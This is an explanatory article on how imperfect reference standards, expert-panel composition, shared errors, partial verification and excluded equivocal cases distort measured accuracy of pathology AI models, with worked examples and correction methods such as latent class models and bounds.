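The choice of experts can matter as much as the rule for combining their answers. Shamshoian and colleagues (2026) tested AIM-HER2, a HER2 scoring model, in *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*. Twenty pathologists scored 200 breast cancers with and without the model's help, at least three weeks apart. A separate panel of five experts scored the same cases by eye to provide the reference.

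With the model's help, the 20 pathologists agreed with one another more often. Their positive percent agreement with the reference also rose at the boundaries between HER2 scores 0 and 1+ and between 1+ and 2+. But the model's measured accuracy was "highly dependent on reference panel composition". A different panel could change the reference label where pathologists disagreed, and *Impact of a machine learning-powered algorithm on pathologist HER2 IHC scoring*, the preprint of the same study, reports that agreement between pathologists was below 70% in a significant fraction of cases.

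The choice of panel can change whether an AI's score is counted as correct. In a hypothetical example, an AI and three of five experts score a slide 1+, while the other two experts score it 0. Of the ten possible three-expert panels, seven have a majority for 1+, so the AI is counted as right, and the other three have a majority for 0, so it is counted as wrong. If the same two experts gave the lower score on 30 of 200 slides, replacing one panel with another could change the AI's measured accuracy by 15 percentage points.

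PathAI developed AIM-HER2, and *Accurate quantification of slide level HER2 scores in breast cancer*, by Shanis, Cabeen and colleagues, lists Shamshoian among the company's staff. A developer has an interest in showing that its model helps pathologists, and could also blame a low score on the panel. However, the finding about panel composition also casts doubt on favourable accuracy figures, including PathAI's own.

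The choice of reference made less difference in the breast biopsy study. In 17 of the 240 cases, the experts had initially disagreed and their final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common answer. When the researchers used the participants' answer as the reference for those 17 cases instead, the results changed little. The switch affected only 7% of the labels, which limited the possible effect.

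Researchers usually look for experienced readers. In the breast study, pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the experts' reference diagnoses 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. But there was no evidence that the experts' diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did.

### What studies report about their panels

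Readers can judge a panel only if the researchers describe it. In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies from all areas of medicine that used an expert panel as the reference standard. About a fifth concerned cancer, and 31% tested software such as AI.

The median panel had three experts. A quarter of the studies used one or two experts per patient, 48% used three or four, and 13% used five or more. The rest did not give a number. In 33% of studies, the experts worked independently and the researchers combined their answers by a rule or excluded cases without unanimous agreement. In 27%, the experts discussed every case. In another 11%, they discussed only the cases they disagreed on, and in 8%, those cases went to another expert.

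Many studies left out basic information:

| Missing information | Studies |
|---|---|
| How the panel reached its decision | 66 (21%) |
| The experts' specialties | 44 (14%) |
| The number of experts per panel | 40 (13%) |
| Whether the same experts judged every patient | 37 (12%) |
| Whether the panel saw the result of the test under evaluation | 18 (6%) |

Independent panels often had only two experts, who can't form a majority if they disagree, and no stated procedure for handling disagreements. Only 5% of the studies recorded how certain the experts were. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend recording this and using it in the analysis. They also note that researchers still don't know how the number of experts affects a panel's accuracy, so there is no established minimum size.

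### Keeping the readers separate

Instead of combining the readings, researchers can compare the AI with each pathologist in turn and check whether it disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other.

A project led by scientists at the FDA is developing this approach for tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, immune cells whose density helps predict survival in some breast cancers. *A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (Dudgeon, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes the pilot study. A pathologist marked ten small regions on each of 64 biopsy slides. Other pathologists then estimated what percentage of the tissue around the tumour these cells occupied.

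By the end of the pilot, 29 pathologists had made 7,373 estimates. The disagreement grew with the density of the cells, as *Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations* reports:

| Average estimate for the region | Typical difference between estimates (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 4.5 points |
| 11–40% | 14.3 points |
| 41–100% | 26.3 points |

A 14-point difference between an AI and a pathologist is therefore far outside the usual range in a region with few lymphocytes, but well within it in a region with many.

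Dudgeon and colleagues considered averaging the pathologists' estimates, but this would leave their disagreement out of the AI's measured performance. They proposed comparing the AI with each pathologist's own estimate instead:

mean squared error = average of (AI's estimate − one pathologist's estimate)², taken over all pathologists, cases and regions

Suppose three pathologists estimate the density in a region at 10%, 30% and 50%, and the AI estimates 30%. Against their average, the AI has no error. Against the individual pathologists, its errors are 20, 0 and 20 points, and its root mean squared error is about 16 points. The larger figure shows that the correct density is uncertain.

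The pathologists in this example differ from one another by 20, 20 and 40 points, a root mean square of 28. The AI is closer to them than they are to each other, but this doesn't prove that it is better, because an estimate near the middle of a group tends to be closer to its members than they are to one another. Dudgeon and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier study, in which an algorithm correlated better with the pathologists' consensus (0.73) than two pathologists did with each other (0.66). The two figures are not comparable, because a consensus removes some of the individual variation. A fairer test would compare both the algorithm and a left-out pathologist with the same remaining readers.

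Keeping readers separate also complicates the statistics. Estimates from the same pathologist tend to be correlated, as do estimates for regions from the same patient, so 7,373 estimates contain much less information than 7,373 independent cases would. If the AI's estimates are consistently lower than the pathologists', the comparison can't show which of them is biased. The disagreement in the pilot led the FDA team to consider a proficiency test for its readers.

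### Is a single label worth having?

The main argument for a single label is that doctors have to make a decision. If two of three pathologists see cancer, the patient still either has a mastectomy or does not. Sensitivity and specificity also require a definite answer for each case, and one set of labels makes it easy to compare models. When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a lymph node contains cancer, keeping every opinion can give an obvious mistake the same status as the correct answer.

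Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, uses plasma cells in bone marrow to argue against relying on a single label. These cells range from normal to highly abnormal, and doctors diagnose myeloma partly by whether abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. Gitau writes that when two specialists classify a borderline cell differently, neither is simply wrong. A majority vote hides that the cell was borderline, so 94% accuracy against such labels doesn't mean the AI matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

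One alternative is a soft label, which records a probability for each diagnosis. If six of ten readers score a slide 1+ and four score it 0, the soft label is 60% for 1+ and 40% for 0. Researchers can then give an AI a better score when its probabilities are closer to these. But the percentages describe the readers' opinions, so they could be wrong in the same way as a vote. If all ten make the same mistake, the soft label is 100% for the wrong answer. With three readers, the percentages are also very coarse.

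A single label is easiest to justify when further evidence, such as a deeper section or a DNA test, can settle the diagnosis. It is harder to justify when people have drawn a boundary across a continuum. For the lowest levels of HER2, for instance, researchers quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models* say there is no universally accepted reference standard or threshold based on patients' outcomes. In these cases, researchers should report how the AI compares with the whole range of readers.

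Researchers can do both if they keep every reader's original answer alongside the final label. Suppose three pathologists score 100 slides, agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. An AI matches the majority on 67 of the unanimous slides and 15 of the split ones, for an accuracy of 82%. On the other 15 split slides, it matches the pathologist in the minority. Its 18 apparent errors are therefore 15 answers that one pathologist also gave and three that contradict all of them. On average, the AI agrees with an individual pathologist on 82% of slides, and two pathologists agree with each other on 80%. The three slides on which the AI contradicts everyone are the most likely to involve a clear mistake, either by the AI or by all three pathologists.

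## Calculating how errors in the reference change measured accuracy

Whichever rule researchers use to produce one label per case, some labels will be wrong. If they know roughly how many, they can calculate how far these errors shift an AI's measured accuracy. The shift depends on how common the disease is and whether the AI makes the same mistakes as the reference standard.

### When the errors are independent

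Suppose 200 of 1,000 biopsies contain cancer, and an AI has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% each. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, so it misses 10 of the 200 cancers and reports cancer in 16 of the 800 benign biopsies.

If the AI's errors are independent of the reference's, the AI detects 90% of the cancers that the reference found and 90% of those it missed. The same goes for the benign biopsies. The counts below are averages over many such studies, so some are fractions.

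| | Both positive | Only reference positive | Only AI positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cancers | 171 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 800 benign | 1.6 | 14.4 | 78.4 | 705.6 |
| All 1,000 | 172.6 | 33.4 | 87.4 | 706.6 |

Researchers see only the bottom row. The reference classifies 206 biopsies as positive and the AI classifies 172.6 of them the same way, so its apparent sensitivity is 83.8%. The reference classifies 794 as negative and the AI matches it on 706.6, for an apparent specificity of 89.0%. Most of the lost sensitivity comes from the 16 benign biopsies that the reference classifies as cancer. The AI correctly classifies 14.4 of these as benign, but each one counts as a missed cancer.

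The same calculation works for any study. Let p be the proportion of cases with cancer, Se and Sp the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR those of the reference:

apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × SeR + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − SpR)] / [p × SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp × SpR + p(1 − Se)(1 − SeR)] / [(1 − p) × SpR + p(1 − SeR)]

In each numerator, the first term covers cases where the AI and the reference are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong.

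Because p appears in both formulas, the same AI tested against the same reference gets different results in different hospitals. The AI's apparent sensitivity would be 67.1% if 5% of the biopsies contained cancer and 88.4% if half did. When a disease is very common, apparent specificity falls instead. In the simulations by Chavoshi and colleagues, labels with 90% sensitivity reduced a perfect model's apparent specificity to about 53% when 90% of cases were positive.

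In the 1,000-case example, even a perfect AI would match the reference on only 190 of the 206 positives (92.2%) and 784 of the 794 negatives (98.7%).

### When the AI repeats the reference's mistakes

Suppose the same AI, still 90% sensitive and 90% specific, is wrong on every case that the reference gets wrong. Its 20 missed cancers include the 10 that the reference misses, and its 80 false positives include the reference's 16.

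| | Both positive | Only reference positive | Only AI positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cancers | 180 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 800 benign | 16 | 0 | 64 | 720 |
| All 1,000 | 196 | 10 | 64 | 730 |

The apparent sensitivity is now 196/206 (95.1%), and the apparent specificity is 730/794 (91.9%). The AI makes as many mistakes as before, but 26 of them count as correct answers.

To allow for this conditional dependence, the formulas need one more term. Let c₁ be the share of cancers that both the AI and the reference miss, minus the share they would both miss if their errors were independent. Let c₀ be the corresponding figure for false positives in benign cases. Statisticians call these covariances. The extra term, p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀, goes into both numerators. In the example:

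- c₁ = 10/200 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.045
- c₀ = 16/800 − 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.018
- extra term = 0.2 × 0.045 + 0.8 × 0.018 = 0.0234

This adds 23.4 cases per 1,000 to the agreements on positives and another 23.4 to the agreements on negatives.

Real studies will usually fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap:

| AI | Share of the reference's errors it repeats | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
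|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitive, 90% specific | None | 82.5% | 88.7% |
| 90% sensitive, 90% specific | 10% (independent errors) | 83.8% | 89.0% |
| 90% sensitive, 90% specific | Half | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| 90% sensitive, 90% specific | All | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Perfect | None | 92.2% | 98.7% |

The AI that repeats every error in the reference has a higher apparent sensitivity than a perfect AI. In this example, no model can have an apparent sensitivity above 92.2% unless it repeats some of the reference's false positives, so a very high value is a reason to suspect shared errors.

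Shared errors always increase the AI's agreement with the reference, but its apparent accuracy can still be too low. In this example, the AI's sensitivity is overstated only if it repeats more than about 59% of the reference's errors, and its specificity only if it repeats more than about 41%. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) describes a test and a reference that are both 80% sensitive and 80% specific, with moderately dependent errors. The test's apparent sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of specificity. With an error correlation of 0.5, for instance, the formula gives an apparent sensitivity of 69% when 10% of patients have the disease and 89% when 90% do.

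A poorer reference can overstate a test's accuracy by more. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference detects only half of the infections but never gives a false positive. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears 80% sensitive if its errors are independent of the reference's errors. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the test appears 96% sensitive.

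### Where shared errors come from

If the same pathologists labelled the training and test data, an AI can learn their habitual mistakes, such as calling a certain benign lesion cancer. Occasional slips are less of a problem because they follow no visible pattern for the AI to learn.

An AI and its reference standard don't always share errors when their labels come from the same source. In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, the blinded readers changed the labels of 28 of the 50 images. The AI matched the original label on 17 of those 28 (61%) and on 18 of the other 22 (82%), so it was no more likely to match the disputed labels than the others. However, the researchers had selected the images to contain fixed numbers of AI errors, so the result can't show how the model behaves in general.

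The AI and the reference can also make the same error because they depend on the same specimen. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) gives the example of COVID-19 tests that use swabs from the same part of the nose or throat. If that spot has no virus, a laboratory PCR test and a rapid antigen test will probably both be negative, however good they are. Similarly, an AI and a pathologist are both likely to miss a tumour if they are given the same torn or badly stained slide.

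A third cause is that the AI and the panel rely on the same kind of evidence. If both read H&E slides, both can misjudge a tumour that looks benign on H&E, even when the panel is blinded.

Even without any of these causes, the errors of the AI and the reference can be dependent because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 100 of the 200 cancers are obvious and the AI and the reference detect all of them. Of the 100 difficult ones, the AI misses 20 and the reference misses 10, independently. On average, they will have two missed cancers in common, whereas their overall error rates would predict one if their errors were independent across all 200. The increase is small in this example, but exact independence is unlikely whenever tumours vary in size or stage.

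### Claims that an AI beats pathologists

When pathologists supply the reference diagnosis, an AI that correctly diagnoses a case they got wrong is marked wrong. To work around this, researchers often score the AI and a separate group of pathologists against the same reference panel. This comparison is fair only if the panel's errors affect both scores equally.

Suppose that the AI learned from the panel's labels and repeats all of its errors, while an outside pathologist makes fewer errors but makes them independently. In the 1,000-case example, their results could be:

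| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 90% | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Outside pathologist | 95% | 95% | 88.0% | 93.9% |

In the study, the AI would appear to detect more cancers than the pathologist, even though it misses 20 and the pathologist misses 10. The bias can also favor the pathologist, if the pathologist being tested trained with the panel and the AI learned from molecular results.

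*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that nobody can claim a model is better than people without estimating how often each is right. For cases where the true answers are unknown, it proposes calculating an upper limit for the human labellers' average accuracy and a lower limit for the model's accuracy. The claim is justified if the model's lower limit is above the human upper limit.

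Small differences between two models are hard to interpret for the same reason. The reference in the example mislabels 26 of 1,000 cases. If model A matches 930 of the labels and model B matches 900, A appears to lead by three percentage points. But if A repeats all 26 errors and B repeats none, A is actually right in 904 cases and B in 926, so B is more accurate.

With two possible diagnoses, the true difference in accuracy between the models can differ from the apparent one by up to twice the reference's error rate, or 5.2 points here. A model with an apparent lead of 10 points would therefore be more accurate even in the worst case. If both models repeat the same number of the reference's errors, the apparent difference in overall accuracy is exactly right, but researchers rarely know whether they do, and can't find out by testing more cases against the same reference.

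Changing the reference panel can also change which errors the panel and the model share, which may help explain Shamshoian's findings on panel composition and PathAI's HER2 model.

### Correcting for known error rates

When Valenstein's *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards* (1990) appeared in a pathology journal, statisticians had already published formulas to correct for a reference's known error rates. A simple comparison of the methods is to apply them to the same data, so take the version of the example in which the AI repeats half of the reference's errors:

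| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 183 | 77 | 260 |
| AI negative | 23 | 717 | 740 |
| Total | 206 | 794 | 1,000 |

The apparent sensitivity is 88.8% and the apparent specificity is 90.3%. The researchers don't know that the true figures are both 90%, but they know from earlier work that the reference is 95% sensitive and 98% specific.

The correction published by Staquet and colleagues reverses the formulas for independent errors:

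- Corrected sensitivity = (AI positives × SpR − cases positive only on the AI) / (reference positives − all cases × (1 − SpR)) = (260 × 0.98 − 77) / (206 − 20) = 95.6%
- Corrected specificity = (AI negatives × SeR − cases positive only on the reference) / (all cases × SeR − reference positives) = (740 × 0.95 − 23) / (950 − 206) = 91.4%

If the errors had been independent, the correction would have returned exactly 90% for both. Here, it gives a sensitivity of 95.6%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 88.8%. If the AI had repeated all of the reference's errors, the corrected sensitivity would have been 102.6%. Researchers would notice that 102.6% is impossible, but 95.6% looks plausible.

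Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested this correction on simulated data. The correction was accurate when the errors were independent, whether the reference was better or worse than the test. It performed poorly when the errors were dependent, and it could give impossible values when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%.

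They also applied it to 261 patients with HIV who were being checked for precancerous changes in the anus. The test was a microscopic examination of loose cells, and the reference was a punch biopsy. Measured against the biopsy, the cell test had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 89%. An earlier study had estimated the biopsy's own sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. Correcting for those errors raised the cell test's sensitivity to 89% and its specificity to 96%.

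This could change a doctor's opinion of the test, but it depends heavily on the biopsy's assumed specificity. The same formula would give the cell test a sensitivity of 75% if that specificity were 95% instead of 91%, and 106% if it were 88%. The published 95% confidence interval, 79% to 95%, does not account for this uncertainty.

Error rates taken from another study may also be wrong for the new one. A panel that rarely errs on ordinary biopsies will err more often on a test set full of borderline lesions, so researchers should measure the reference's accuracy on cases like those in the test set.

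### Latent class models

Latent class models, such as the Dawid–Skene method for weighting readers, use the pattern of agreement between tests to estimate a hidden category, which is meant to be the true diagnosis. They don't require the error rates to be known in advance.

One AI and one reference don't provide enough information for this, because their two-by-two table supplies only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

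In 1980, Hui and Walter found a way around this by using two populations. Two tables supply six numbers, and there are now six unknowns, because the second population adds only its own prevalence. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions behind the method:

1. The disease is more common in one population than in the other.
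2. Each test is equally accurate in both populations.
3. The tests' errors are independent, given the true disease state.

The first assumption is easy to satisfy, for example by using a screening clinic and a cancer centre. But cancers at the cancer centre may be larger and easier to recognise, which would violate the second assumption. The third is doubtful when the AI and the pathologist both read H&E.

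Suppose that researchers collect the 1,000 biopsies in the example and another large set in which half contain cancer. The AI and the reference are equally accurate in both sets, and the AI again repeats half of the reference's errors. Apart from chance variation, the Hui–Walter model would estimate the following:

| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI sensitivity | 90% | 92.1% |
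| AI specificity | 90% | 90.8% |
| Reference sensitivity | 95% | 97.5% |
| Reference specificity | 98% | 99.0% |

All four estimates are too high, because the model interprets shared errors as evidence that both tests are right.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, shows that this happens under fairly general conditions. The model in effect chooses the hidden category that makes the tests look as accurate as possible, and that category may not be the disease. Spencer illustrates this with three hearing tests given to 666 people, using data from Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*. A gold standard was also available, so it was possible to check the model's estimates:

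| Hearing test | False positive rate: model | False positive rate: gold standard | False negative rate: model | False negative rate: gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

In another of Spencer's examples, a survey asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade. University records showed that 26.2% of those with a D or an F denied it on the first question, but the latent class model estimated only 2.1%. The estimate was too low because people who hide a bad grade on one question will probably hide it on the next, and the model treats consistent answers as accurate.

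Researchers can add covariance terms to a latent class model, but the number of unknowns grows quickly. Three tests supply seven independent numbers, while a model with two covariances for each pair of tests has 13 unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a model for colorectal cancer that avoids this problem by assuming that the reference has no false positives and that its errors are independent of the index test's. The assumption of independence is in doubt when an AI reads the same slides as the reference panel.

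The data may not reveal a wrong assumption either. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that with only a few tests, models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* therefore recommends deciding in advance, based on how the tests work, which ones are likely to be dependent.

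Latent class models are most convincing in pathology when the tests examine different things, such as the AI's reading of H&E, a protein stain and a DNA test. If the only inputs are readings of the same H&E slide by an AI and two pathologists, the hidden category the model infers is probably closer to "looks like cancer on H&E" than to "is cancer".

### Bounds without assuming independence

Researchers can calculate the lowest and highest accuracy compatible with the data instead of assuming that the test's errors are independent of the reference's. Obradović derives the narrowest possible limits for the case where the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known but nothing is known about how its errors overlap with the test's.

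For the 1,000 cases in which the AI repeats half of the errors, the reference's error rates imply that 200 cases are cancers, 16 of the 206 reference positives are benign, and 10 of the 794 reference negatives are cancers.

- **Lowest sensitivity:** The AI calls 183 of the reference positives cancer. At worst, these include all 16 benign cases, which leaves 167 cancers. It also misses all 10 cancers among the reference negatives. Its sensitivity is 167/200, or 83.5%.
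- **Highest sensitivity:** All 183 are cancers, and the AI also detects the other 10. Its sensitivity is 193/200, or 96.5%.

The specificity can be calculated from the AI's 260 positive calls. If 167 are cancers, 93 are false positives and the specificity is 88.4%. If 193 are cancers, 67 are false positives and the specificity is 91.6%. Sensitivity and specificity are both at their lower limits in the first case and both at their upper limits in the second.

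The range narrows if we also assume what Obradović calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the test is at least as likely to repeat the error as to avoid it. The AI then detects at most five of the 10 cancers that the reference missed and repeats at least eight of the reference's 16 false positives. This lowers the highest possible sensitivity to (183 − 8 + 5)/200, or 90%. The assumption is reasonable if most of the reference's errors come from poor slides or misleading H&E appearances, but less so if they are clerical mistakes.

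Bounds can be narrow enough to be useful. Obradović reanalysed the manufacturer's study of a widely used COVID-19 antigen test. Measured against PCR, the test appeared to miss 8.3% of infections in the interim results and 15.4% in the final ones. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the test actually missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections in the final data, a range well above both published rates.

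### Trying several assumptions

Researchers seldom know a reference's error rates exactly. In a sensitivity analysis, they repeat the calculation with a range of plausible values and report how much the answer changes. (The name has nothing to do with diagnostic sensitivity.) Using the same 1,000 results, the AI's true sensitivity could be any of the following:

| Assumed reference sensitivity and specificity | AI repeats none of its errors | Half | All |
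|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 99% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 86.6% |
| 95% and 98% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| 90% and 98% | 96.6% | 87.8% | 79.1% |

A claim that the AI detects at least 85% of cancers holds across the whole range in the top row. In the other two rows, it fails if the AI repeats all of the reference's errors. The range is about 6 percentage points wide with the best reference and more than 17 with the worst, so improving the reference can narrow the range more than any statistical adjustment.

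The assumed dependence between the model and the reference can matter more than anything else in the analysis. When Olayinka varied this assumption for HoVer-Net and the pathologists who labelled NuCLS, the estimated agreement for labels made with suggestions ranged from 0.41 to 0.64.

Researchers can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by applying a better test, such as IHC or sequencing, to a random sample of cases. The sample has to include cases where the AI and the reference agree, because retesting only the disagreements would miss every error they share.

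## Handling untested, excluded and disputed cases

Researchers rarely have enough money or tissue to apply their best test to every case. They may sequence only some tumours, leave out slides that experts disagree on, or recheck a diagnosis only when the AI contradicts it. These shortcuts distort the AI's measured accuracy when the choice of cases depends on the AI's answers or on how difficult they are to diagnose.

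### Cases that never get the reference test

In partial verification, researchers apply the reference standard to only some cases. This happens easily in pathology because suspicious findings lead to further tests. A pathologist may order IHC to check a slide that an AI marks as cancer, but probably nobody will order it for a slide that both the AI and the pathologist classify as benign.

Suppose an AI with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% reads 1,000 biopsies, of which 200 contain cancer. It calls 260 positive and 740 negative. The laboratory has a test that is always right, and applies it to all 260 positives but to only 74 of the negatives, chosen at random. On average, the results will be:

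| | Cancer | Benign | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 180 | 80 | 0 |
| AI negative | 2 | 72 | 666 |

The tested cases alone give a sensitivity of 180/182 (98.9%) and a specificity of 72/152 (47.4%). Sensitivity looks very high because the laboratory did little testing for cancers the AI had missed, while most of the benign cases the AI cleared are absent from the table, which makes specificity look far too low.

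Weighting the tested negatives corrects the estimates. The laboratory tested one in ten negatives, so each represents ten. The two missed cancers become 20 and the 72 benign cases become 720, which gives a sensitivity of 180/200 and a specificity of 720/800, both 90%. If the laboratory had tested no negatives, weighting could not help, because the apparent sensitivity would be 100% and the apparent specificity 0% regardless of the AI's accuracy.

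Arifin and Yusof (2025) give a real example from cardiology in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease, only 471 went on to angiography, the invasive reference test, and 427 of those had a positive scan. Among the 471, the scan had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. A standard correction by Begg and Greenes assumes that untested patients resemble tested patients with the same scan result. It gives a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 59% for these data. The corrected sensitivity is fragile because it depends on five diseased patients among the 44 who had angiography after a negative scan.

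Small samples of negatives cause the same difficulty in the biopsy example. The laboratory will find two missed cancers on average, but it could easily find none or four, and the estimated sensitivity would then be 100% or 82%. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, give formulas for this uncertainty. They studied algorithms that search medical records for an outcome such as the return of a breast cancer, and their design is to review every positive and a random sample of negatives. If m is the number of negatives reviewed, f is that number as a fraction of all negatives, and q is the share of reviewed negatives that turn out to have the disease, then:

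variance of q = (1 − f) × q(1 − q) / (m − 1)

With 74 of the 740 negatives tested, the formulas give a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 97% for sensitivity. Testing 370 would narrow it to 85% to 93%. Specificity is already precise to within half a percentage point, so the missed cancers determine how large the sample has to be. These intervals apply only to the 1,000 biopsies in the study, and generalising to other patients would require wider ones.

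Weighting also requires that the choice of which negatives to test depended only on information the researchers recorded, such as the AI's answer. Suppose the 74 negatives were tested because their slides had worried a pathologist, and that they included 10 of the 20 missed cancers. Multiplying those 10 by ten would give an estimate of 100 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 64%. If the pathologist had noted which slides were worrying, and the laboratory had tested some of the others too, the researchers could weight the two groups separately. Otherwise they have to assume how much more likely a patient with cancer was to be tested, try several values and report the range of results.

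### Cases that get a different reference test

In differential verification, every case has a label, but the labels come from tests of different quality. This is easier to overlook than missing results because the data look complete.

For instance, researchers might use IHC for the 260 biopsies that the AI classified as positive and the original pathology report for the other 740. If the original pathologists had also missed 10 of the 20 cancers that the AI missed, those 10 would count as true negatives, and the AI's apparent sensitivity would be 180/190, or 94.7%.

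A milder form occurs in *Intraoperative Imprint Cytology Versus Frozen Section for Sentinel Lymph Node Assessment*, where the laboratory cut deeper into a node only if the intraoperative and permanent readings disagreed. Frozen section found 54 of 61 metastases (88.5%) and had no false positives among the 48 negative nodes. A frozen section that looked falsely positive at first would have triggered deeper cuts, which could have found a metastasis and made the reading a true positive. The 48 nodes that were negative on both readings got only the routine sections. If deeper cuts had revealed metastases in four of them, the sensitivity would have been 54/65, or 83.1%.

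The simplest remedy is to give every case the same tests. If the better test is too expensive to use on every case, researchers can apply it to a random sample of the cases that would otherwise get the weaker one, and weight the results as before.

### Leaving out the difficult cases

Researchers have an understandable reason for excluding equivocal cases: if the experts can't settle the diagnosis, nobody can say whether the AI was right. But slides that divide experts tend to be hard for an AI as well, so removing them raises its accuracy. It can also change which of two models looks better:

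| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 850 clear slides | 95% correct | 94% correct |
| 150 equivocal slides | 65% correct | 85% correct |
| All 1,000 slides | 90.5% correct | 92.7% correct |

Model A scores one percentage point higher than model B when researchers exclude the equivocal slides, but two points lower on all the slides that a hospital would see.

In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Schnitt and colleagues reported in *Fully Automated Artificial Intelligence Solution for Human Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor 2* that a HER2 scoring program matched 92.1% of high-confidence scores. They had excluded the 28 of 120 slides on which fewer than four of five specialists agreed. Across all 120 slides, the specialists' average agreement was 72.4%.

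The specialists disagreed more on the excluded slides than on the rest. No more than three of them gave the same score on any excluded slide, so at most four of the ten possible pairs of specialists agreed, compared with at least six on each retained slide.

The program's accuracy on all 120 slides could be anywhere from 71%, if it was wrong on every excluded slide, to 94%, if it was right on all of them. If it was right on half of the excluded slides, its accuracy would be 82%. Where three of the five specialists gave the same score, the researchers could have reported the program's agreement with that majority separately, as a less certain result.

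The study also tested four other pathologists, whose accuracy rose from 85.3% without the program to 88.0% with it. Both figures come from the same high-confidence slides, so the comparison is fair for those slides, but it doesn't show whether the program helps with the ones pathologists find hardest.

Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *AI for pathologists*, tested a program that marks possible metastases in lymph nodes. They excluded equivocal diagnoses and slides with artefacts, dead tissue, poor staining or very little nodal tissue, but did not report how many slides this removed. On the remaining 172 slides, six readers averaged 93.3% accuracy both with and without the program, and took 42 seconds per slide with it instead of 55. The time saved might be smaller on doubtful slides, where readers have to think about each marked area. The reference diagnoses were also partly based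 on the program's map, which could favour readers who used it.

The selection may also have made the test harder, because every slide needed a matching IHC stain, which pathologists often order when the H&E slide leaves them in doubt. Without a count of the excluded slides, nobody can tell whether the test became easier or harder overall.

### When an exclusion is justified

Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, advise developers to define the AI's intended images before collecting any, with examples of images that are in and out of scope. Developers can then exclude images outside that scope, but should keep artefacts and unusual tissue that the product will encounter in use. The images should come from the point in the laboratory's routine where the AI would read them, after any quality checks the laboratory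 already performs.

Perincheri, Levi and colleagues (2021) tested Paige Prostate, a commercial program, on scans of 1,876 needle biopsy cores from 118 patients at Yale in *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*. Of the cores that pathologists had diagnosed as cancer or as atypical, the program classified 46 as "not suspicious". Sixteen of these 46 scans were unreadable, mostly because they were out of focus, and the researchers excluded them from the final accuracy figures.

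All 16 cores contained cancer. The program flagged seven of the scans as unlike its training images, so a pathologist would presumably have checked them. It labeled the other nine "not suspicious". In a hospital with no further check on scan quality, those nine would be missed cancers, and the researchers note that at least two patients with cancer would have received a benign diagnosis. Excluding the nine is reasonable only if the hospital has a procedure that would catch them.

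When researchers can't resolve a case, they can keep it in the study and calculate the accuracy twice. FDA suggests this for equivocal results from the test under evaluation, counting them first as positive and then as negative, although it warns that this won't suit every study. The same arithmetic works when the reference is undecided. Suppose a panel labels 200 slides as cancer and 750 as benign, and can't decide on 50. The AI calls 180 of the cancers, 75 of the benign slides and 30 of the undecided ones positive:

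| Undecided slides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Counted as cancer | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| Counted as benign | 90.0% | 86.9% |

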